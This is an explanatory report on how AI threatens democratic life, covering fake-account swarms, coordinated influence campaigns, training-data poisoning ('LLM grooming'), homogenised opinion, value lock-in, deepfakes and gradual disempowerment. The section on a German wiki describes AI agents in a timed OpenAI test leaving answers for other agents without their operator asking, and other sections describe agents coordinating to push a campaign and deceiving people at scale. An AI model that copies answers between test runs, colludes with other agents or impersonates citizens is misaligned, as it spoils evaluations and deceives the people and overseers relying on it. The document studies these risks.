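A swarm can misrepresent public opinion without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 real people post about a proposal and 40 per cent of them support it. If 500 agents join, all in favour, a reader sees 400 + 500 = 900 supporters among 1,500 posters, or 60 per cent. More generally, if a share s of n real posters are in favour, the number of agents needed to produce a tie is

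a = n(1 − 2s)

In the example, 200 agents would be enough. The calculation gives every poster the same visibility, but agents that post more often or attract more replies would fill more of the feed.

The next step depends on readers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that people update their opinions according to what their peers seem to think more than according to evidence, and that they may pass the false consensus on. Real citizens' judgements then become correlated, which weakens the benefit that Condorcet's theorem describes. When n people estimate something and average their answers, their errors partly cancel. If each error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is

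σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.05, m is about 20. Adding people barely increases m, because it can never exceed 1/r. Even with a million people and the same correlation, m would still be about 20. A poll of 20 independent people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a poll of 1,000.

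The formula assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated, which is never exactly true. Correlation also has innocent causes, such as watching the same news programme, and people who copy an accurate source will all be right. A swarm adds a shared influence that citizens mistake for many separate ones. Readers who think 50 posts from one campaign come from 50 neighbours can't know to count them as one opinion.

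### Harms that follow from false crowds

The forecast includes harms beyond the false appearance of a majority. A swarm could tell each community a different story, making agreement between communities harder. It could also send thousands of apparently spontaneous insults to a journalist or candidate, who might leave public life before anyone had shown that the abuse was coordinated. In the most extreme case, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues imagine agents spreading doubts about courts and electoral commissions until voters accept a postponed election or the rejection of certified results. Each successive harm depends on more people responding as the operator hopes, and the evidence for the later ones is correspondingly limited.

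Swarms of AI accounts could do some harm even if they persuade nobody. Once people suspect that many accounts are fake, they may dismiss real opponents as bots or move to private groups. An operator may therefore benefit from being caught. Users and ranking systems may also rely more on follower counts, verification badges and fame as signs that an account is real. Celebrities and politicians would then draw attention away from ordinary citizens, making people's voices less equal.

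Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that some forces could counter fake accounts. Readers may return to professional journalism, and platforms would lose money if users left in large numbers. But the researchers suspect that platforms would reduce fake activity only as far as needed to keep engagement high, since fake accounts can also inflate the figures on which the platforms' revenue depends.

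### Agents that form conventions

If agents can coordinate without instructions, an operator needs less skill and has less control. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested a simple form of coordination. They paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters, and the instructions did not mention a wider population.

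Groups of 24 agents settled on a single name with all four language models tested, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference, so testing agents one at a time would have missed this bias. In one test with two names, an agent based on Llama 3.1 chose the name M 50.8 per cent of the time at first, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third encounter the figure was 56.3 per cent, because agents reacted differently to equivalent histories involving the two names.

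The researchers then added agents that always used a rival name. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite these tipping points when they warn that swarms might abandon the rules their designers gave them. The warning is plausible, but choosing a letter has none of the moral or political weight of a real norm. Ashery and colleagues also built each group from a single model and paired its agents at random, whereas people on social networks talk repeatedly to the same contacts.

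### A simulated influence campaign

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied coordination in a more political setting. They simulated a social network in which 10 agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users, half of whom sympathised with the campaign. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they met every five steps to review results and agree on a strategy.

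| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of the posts that campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents that knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as agents that planned together. This holds for how closely the agents connected with one another, but less well for how similar their re-shares were, where knowing teammates produced less than half the increase that planning did. Coordination brought the campaign more re-shares, but not more comments or a more varied audience.

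The agents worked out tactics without human guidance, including boosting posts that already did well and repeating shared phrases. But the researchers supplied the political goal, and the public also consisted of language models. Models that readily imitate one another may be easier to influence than people. The researchers ran each version only three times.

### Cooperation that nobody requested

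In one real case, AI agents with no political goal left thousands of messages on a small public German wiki between 24 May and 22 June 2026, while taking a timed test for OpenAI. Each agent had to answer a series of questions about public statistics, and several agents received the same series at slightly different times. Those further ahead wrote down the questions and answers for those behind. OpenAI acknowledged the incident in September, after a Reuters report, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

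In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used the wiki's complete record to study how agents with no memory of earlier runs developed shared habits. They analysed 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test. The agents chose pages, names and wording roughly in proportion to what they could see. For example, if a page took up a fifth of the list of recent edits, an agent chose it about a fifth of the time.

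For wording, the researchers used the formula

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here ρ is the share of earlier uses on the page that take form A, and μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities that an agent writes A or the alternative form B out of habit, regardless of what is on the page. If μ_A and μ_B are both 0.05 and 80 per cent of the earlier uses are A, the next agent writes A with a probability of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. This rule was enough to reproduce pages that were internally consistent but differed from each other.

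A population of agents that copy one another is easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the convention for later arrivals. An outsider could exploit this to redirect a political swarm, and an early message could also redirect it by accident. Agreement among agents can also be weak evidence that they are right, because they may be copying one another, as people do.

The cooperation may not have helped. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) examined 510 groups of test runs and found no robust link between coordination and documented progress. The records did not include the correct answers, so he could not measure accuracy. Lütje also cites critics who argue that seemingly spontaneous behaviour may come from a model's training data. The wiki still shows that agents can begin to cooperate without their operator asking them to. However, these agents were sharing test answers and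 did not try to pass as a crowd of citizens.

### How people misread Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how hard it is to tell who is behind such accounts. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. Within days of the opening, agents there had apparently founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity, which many observers took as a sign that the agents were acting independently.

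*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate autonomous posts from human-prompted ones by their timing. The software behind the agents normally woke them at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap. A low ratio indicates a regular schedule, and a high one suggests that a person intervened. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

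The timing of posts does not reliably show whether a person is directing an agent. An agent may post irregularly because of a technical fault, and an agent following a person's instructions may post at regular intervals. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set out what each Moltbook agent believes and how it behaves. *MoltNet* (2026) found that 148,000 agents converged on the norms of their communities and objected when others broke them. Human direction and unplanned group behaviour can therefore occur together, which makes it difficult to decide who is responsible for what a swarm does.

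### The undisclosed test on Reddit

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on members of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to replies that change their mind. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months without telling anyone that a language model had written them, whereas Moltbook's users knew that its accounts were AI agents. Some of the researchers' accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

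According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments. The forum's moderators made the test public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish, so the figures never went through peer review. The comparison was also not randomised, and the forum attracts people who have asked others to change their minds.

The test gives stronger evidence that AI accounts can go undetected than that they can persuade people. For months, the accounts took part in a community of experienced debaters who were used to scrutinising arguments. Readers also tend to accept testimony about personal experience without asking for proof, which gives an invented life story an advantage over a campaign chatbot's figures. But people chose the forum, the method and the disguise, and the accounts did not coordinate to simulate a majority.

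### Counterfeit letters, comments and survey answers

Officials often gauge public opinion by counting letters, public comments and survey answers. All three reach officials directly, so an operator of AI accounts can use them without first attracting an audience.

In 2020, the American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails on six issues to about 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Their paper, *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), reports that legislators answered the AI emails only about two percentage points less often than the students' emails. The replies show that machine-written emails took up time meant for constituents, even with a model that is now very outdated. They don't prove that anyone believed the emails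 or changed a vote, since many offices answer all their mail.

Public consultations attracted fake comments before language models could write well. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Many of the fake comments repeated the same text, which investigators could search for. Language models remove that clue by wording each comment differently. In a 2019 study, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 different AI-written comments to a federal consultation on a health programme in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments received, and he later withdrew them. People asked to pick out the AI comments did no better than chance.

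Even fewer fake responses can change the result of an opinion poll. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that kept to an assigned personality and passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated answers. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. In a close race where a poll of 1,000 people splits 510 to 490, adding 21 fake answers for the trailing candidate would put that candidate ahead.

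A lead that small is within the poll's margin of error, so careful readers should not have relied on it anyway. Westwood showed what is possible but did not measure how many respondents in real polls are machines. Polls that recruit people at random by post are also harder to flood than websites that pay anyone who signs up. Even so, a legislator who distrusts letters, comments and polls has fewer ways to learn what real constituents want.

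### Writing for the next model

Fabricated text can also outlast the campaign that produced it. If an operator publishes the same claim on many sites, crawlers (programs that gather web pages automatically) may add those pages to a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the claim for people who never visited the sites. A chatbot that searches the web can find the claim sooner, without new training.

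Researchers call the deliberate use of this route "LLM (large language model) grooming". Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the operators are publishing mainly for crawlers. This is evidence of an attempt, but it does not show how much of the material remains after developers filter and deduplicate their data, or how often it changes a model's answers.

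The evidence is stronger that political text can influence models once it is in their training data. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe research by Waight and others that found material coordinated by the Chinese state in training collections. Further training on such material made open models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. The government's control of its domestic press had already filled part of the web with its views, so no swarm was needed. A developer who collects the text without noticing its origin may unintentionally pass on a slant that someone else created on purpose.

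### How far influence operations have reached

At least one past campaign gives reason to doubt that large numbers of accounts produce large effects. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian organisation, ran a Twitter campaign around the US presidential election. As Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recount, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

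Early AI operations also had trouble finding an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns that had used its models and rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of reach and impact. Language models had made posts easier to write but had not brought the campaigns real followers. Production has since become more efficient. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility among survey participants. They also mention a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X. Neither example shows that the campaigns changed opinions.

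A swarm of AI accounts can influence people it does not reach directly. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. A swarm there would not reach most citizens online, but the people who are online include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio programmes and everyday conversation. Radio listeners cannot see the suspicious account that started a claim, and an online correction may never reach them.

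Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that models write less convincingly in many African languages, which makes a fully automated campaign harder to run. But the shortage of data in these languages also weakens the software that platforms use to find coordinated accounts, and an operator can hire local people to correct a model's mistakes.

An operator needs fewer agents to create a tie in a small community. If 40 per cent of real posters support a proposal, the operator needs 200,000 equally visible agents among a million posters but only 10 in a residents' group of 50. Members of such a group may know one another and notice ten strangers. An online consultation by a town council has similarly few participants but lacks that protection, and the operator may need to convince only the council.

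## Effects on shared values and shared facts

AI could change what citizens have in common even if nobody runs fake accounts. One fear is that people who consult the same few models will come to write, argue and judge alike. The opposite fear is that AI will leave people disagreeing about what has happened, because chatbots tell different users different things and because convincing fakes make any recording easier to deny.

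A population can converge in one respect and split in another. Suppose two neighbours each ask a chatbot to help them write to a newspaper about a planned hostel for asylum seekers. One believes that crime rose after a similar hostel opened nearby, and the other believes that it fell. Their letters may share a calm tone, a structure and an appeal to balance compassion with safety, yet make opposite claims about crime.

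### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Many email and word-processing programs suggest how to finish a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions influence opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

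Participants whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants accepted only 11.5 per cent of their sentences whole from the assistant, and it also influenced the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

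Few people have fixed opinions about social media, which may have made participants in the earlier study easier to influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up with 2,582 participants published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. The same suggestions had less influence when participants read them as ordinary text.

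Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave some protection against a chatbot that tried to change people's minds. Perhaps people who have been warned can resist an argument more easily than a phrase that fits into their own sentence.

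The researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in both autocomplete experiments, so the results don't show what an ordinary assistant does. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied something closer to everyday use in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 US adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend an action or promote any values. Others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

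Afterwards, participants who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. Participants' advice also did not become detectably more alike. Chatbots can therefore push people in the same direction without making their advice uniform, and a brief shift matters mainly if people consult a chatbot just before they decide.

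### How alike the models are

People who use different models may still grow more alike, because the models' answers overlap substantially. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. By this measure, the average similarity between two models' answers was between 71 and 82 per cent. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

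Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such figures mean little without a suitable comparison. Answers to the same request resemble one another partly because they share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8, the similarity score that marked convergence in the original study. But this doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5 per cent of their own models' metaphors for time used the river. They were able to increase variety by changing the instructions, and they point out that the original study never measured how varied people's answers would be.

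*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human-written essays from 195 *New York Times* debates on political and social issues with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without a neurotic pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this, and another wrote about purification rituals as a search for the sacred.

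When Kim and colleagues asked models for a varied set of essays, a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that human writers had made. The five models together covered 74 per cent, and nearly every argument they missed had been made by only one person. The newspaper had invited these writers, presumably in part because they disagreed, so the gap between models and ordinary citizens is probably smaller.

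### More alike in style, further apart in opinion

In the main study reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident.

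Readers' impressions of different writers also became more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. To a citizen reading such paragraphs, opponents would all sound similarly confident and seem to hold stronger opinions than they did. The writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases and edited it in only 23 per cent.

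This appears to conflict with the findings of Kim and colleagues, whose models took a strong position on yes-or-no questions less often than the human writers did (63.4 per cent of essays against 76.1). The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Kim's models received only the question, while Röttger's received the writer's own rating, notes or paragraph. Models tend to hedge when they aren't given an opinion to express, and to sharpen a user's opinion when they are. The comparison groups also differed, and commentators invited by a newspaper usually write more forcefully than the general public.

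A more uniform style can also make citizens' voices more equal. Pournaras and colleagues describe work by Sharoff on people who struggle to turn their experience into the kind of argument that people take seriously in public debate. A writing assistant could help them. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem much more educated and more likely to be native English speakers, which might help some of them get a fairer hearing.

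### The loop behind value lock-in

Models learn from people's writing and ratings, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop mathematically. One AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every user makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation and combines it with the AI's estimate. The AI then updates its estimate from the users' combined beliefs.

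Two numbers describe how much they trust one another. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false answer, however much evidence arrives later, if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

To see why, suppose the AI becomes one unit more confident without any new evidence. Each user who consults it gains λ₂ units of confidence. The AI then learns from all N − 1 users and gets back an echo of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this product exceeds 1, the echo grows every round and eventually outweighs the users' observations, which add the same amount of evidence each round. With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, and after ten rounds the echo is about 38 times its original size. With both weights at 0.08, the product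 is 0.64, and the echo shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original size over the same period.

The result depends on double counting. Users and the AI treat each other as independent sources, although each has learned from the other. Users also never talk to one another in the model. With millions of users, the condition seems easy to meet if the AI adds up their beliefs. If it averages them instead, each user's weight is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means that lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person may fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge from other sources could break the loop.

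They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by a small OpenAI model. The agents started with opinions from Reddit's Change My View forum on topics such as population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and no real people took part.

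Some experimental evidence supports one half of the loop, the influence of AI systems on people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI system's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. These judgements are much less personal than moral convictions, so λ₂ could be lower for values.

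Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts if new versions return users' earlier ideas to them. Six further tests on the most active users all gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Other changes may have coincided with the updates, and what people type into a chatbot does not always reflect what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

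### Which way the models lean

Convergence would matter more if the models shared a political slant. *IssueBench* (2025) tested for one with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues. It also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

A model's position can also change during a conversation. In controlled debates with four Llama and Qwen models, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) measured how often a model adopted the position its partner argued for. Over five turns, adoption of progressive positions rose from 40.3 to 68.4 per cent, and of conservative positions from 7.3 to 26.7 per cent. These results give some support to both fears, since the models leaned the same way but users on either side could get more agreement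 by persisting.

Other researchers doubt that a model has stable opinions to measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports that models answered a well-known political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely instead of choosing an option, and when the wording changed slightly. A left-wing score on a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how a model helps with an essay. *IssueBench* avoids part of this problem by using requests like the ones real users make.

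Studies of moral and cultural values also disagree about how uniform the models are. Rahman and colleagues cite many audits in which models favoured the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, even after translation. But *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements changed with the language of the question and only partly matched local people's values. The same model may therefore give different moral advice to speakers of different languages without reflecting their own cultures.

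Models draw on a narrower range of values than people do when explaining moral judgements. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared how people and models explained their verdicts on real dilemmas, using a list of 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of those the models mentioned, but 35.2 per cent of those people mentioned. If people adopt the models' explanations, they could still disagree about a dilemma but lose some of the moral vocabulary they once used to discuss it.

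### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. A liar can gain it even if nobody has forged anything, as long as the audience knows that forgery is easy.

Suppose voters think there is a 20 per cent chance that a minister takes bribes, and then a video appears to show the minister taking one. If a guilty minister has a 50 per cent chance of being caught on video and an innocent one has a 1 per cent chance of being convincingly faked, the probability of guilt rises to about 93 per cent. If fakes become ten times as common, the same video raises it to only about 56 per cent. Careful voters should therefore be less certain of the minister's guilt, which helps a minister who is guilty.

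*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Claiming that a story was misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media. The experiments predate the wide availability of realistic AI video, so such denials may now work better against video.

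Fakes can also create doubt without persuading anyone. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers unsure than to mislead them, and unsure viewers trusted news on social media less.

People who lose trust in news can still turn to reliable sources more often. In a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) showed some readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Those readers' trust in news fell, including their trust in the newspaper. But their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5 per cent in the short term, and fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later. When people find it harder to check a story themselves, a source that checks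 it for them becomes more valuable. The participants already read a serious newspaper, however, and people without such a habit might stop believing what they see.

### Dialogues that correct false beliefs

AI can also bring people's beliefs closer to the facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

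This method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling it to use only accurate information made its arguments for the conspiracies much less persuasive, so requiring accuracy favors the truth in a way that conversation alone does not.

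Chatbots are also less effective at correcting misconceptions when people believe they are politically biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested dialogues that corrected misconceptions. Agreement with a misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who were told nothing about the model's politics, and by 0.86 points, about 28 per cent less, among those who had read that it was biased towards the other party. Politicians could therefore weaken accurate corrections by attacking the chatbot that makes them, much as they benefit from calling a true report fake. If each party's supporters came to trust only their own party's model, the dialogues would reach few of the people who most needed them.

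### AI mediators

Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used AI to help people with opposing views write a statement they could all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes a system in which members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the winner of this simulated vote. Members then criticise the statement, and the system produces a revised version in the same way.

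Across the studies, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, by 56 to 44 per cent in a direct comparison. They found the AI's statements clearer and less biased, and participants' opinions often moved closer together afterwards. The revised statements included minority criticism as well as the majority's position. However, the human mediators were other participants without professional training, and the groups did not have to make a decision or live with its results. A statement can also win wide support because it is vague.

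Public acceptance is another obstacle. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected it to be of lower quality. If unwilling people stay away, any common ground the group finds will reflect only the views of those who took part. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes the potential of language models in citizens' assemblies as largely unrealised. He also complains that many platforms are better surveys rather than real deliberation, because participants write brief comments and barely respond to one another.

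### When a change in values is erosion

Views converged among both Tessler's participants and Qiu's simulated agents, but this looks like a success in Tessler's study and a failure in Qiu's. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that something has gone wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the people affected could reflect on the change, contest it and reverse it.

People can reflect on a change in their views only if they know that something is influencing them and can examine its reasons. Jakesch's slanted autocomplete doesn't meet this requirement, because most participants noticed neither the slant nor its effect. Costello's debunking dialogues do better, since participants knew they were talking to an AI and could answer every argument. People can contest a change only if dissenters have a real chance of being heard. Tessler's round of criticism gives them that chance, but a public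 debate written mostly by Kim's models would lose many of the arguments that only one person makes. A change can be reversed only if later evidence and argument still make a difference. In Qiu's mathematical model they no longer do, which is why lock-in would be worse than an ordinary mistake.

People pick up many of their values without thinking, so nearly all moral change would fail a test that required everyone to reflect. The test should be only whether people had the opportunity to reflect. Support for beating schoolchildren declined in many countries partly because people followed those around them. This was still ordinary moral change, because teachers and parents argued about it openly, opponents could organise, and legislatures could have restored the practice. If support had fallen because every writing assistant quietly deleted arguments for corporal punishment, that would have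 eroded the process by which values change, even for people who welcomed the result.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a different standard, based on the opinion changes seen in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue in depth before giving their views. It compares these with the changes that follow a conversation with an AI model. A close match would be reassuring because it would suggest that the model influences people roughly as informed discussion does. But hidden influence could lead people to the same conclusions, and a sound argument could lead them to a conclusion that the poll participants had not considered. The comparison therefore assesses the opinions people reach, but not whether they had a fair chance to resist the influence.

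Users also need alternatives if they are to contest or reverse a change. Someone who suspects a chatbot has a slant can switch to another, but this achieves little if the other has the same slant. More models would help only if their answers differed in substance and people could still find opponents who argued in their own words.

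## Public decisions handed to automated systems

People can't take a benefit claim to another government the way they can switch from a chatbot they distrust. A citizen who disagrees with a public decision needs an official who can explain it and someone with both the power and a reason to change it. When officials rely on software they don't understand, they may be unable to explain its decisions. In the longer term, if automation makes governments need their citizens less, governments could also lose their reason to change decisions that citizens dispute.

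### Why governments have needed their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI takes over the work that made people necessary to them. This loss requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor an AI system that seeks power.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and unintentionally because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that the unintentional influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen these systems run without it.

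Governments need taxes, workers, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law without coercion, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights to its soldiers.

AI might supply much of the revenue, administrative work and security that governments now get from people. If AI did most of the work in the economy, wages would shrink and governments would collect more of their revenue from AI profits. Software could run the administration, while surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace some police and soldiers. Nobody would have to plan the change, since each automated office saves money and each country that holds back risks falling behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue while politicians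 increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

Citizens would lose leverage over their government if it came to depend less on taxes on their wages. If those taxes supply 60 per cent of public revenue, a strike by a quarter of workers costs the government 15 per cent of its revenue. If they supply 10 per cent, the same strike costs it 2.5 per cent, and less still if AI can do the strikers' jobs. The government can then wait much longer before it gives in.

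No country has come close to this. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US economic output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling less of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They think the process could end in human extinction, but relative disempowerment alone would harm democracy.

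### How the economy, culture and state affect one another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can also carry influence that harms people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise lobby against limits on AI and promote the technology's benefits. If it succeeds, it can replace more workers and will have more money to spend on the next campaign. If states also used AI to influence what citizens see and believe, citizens would find it harder to organise.

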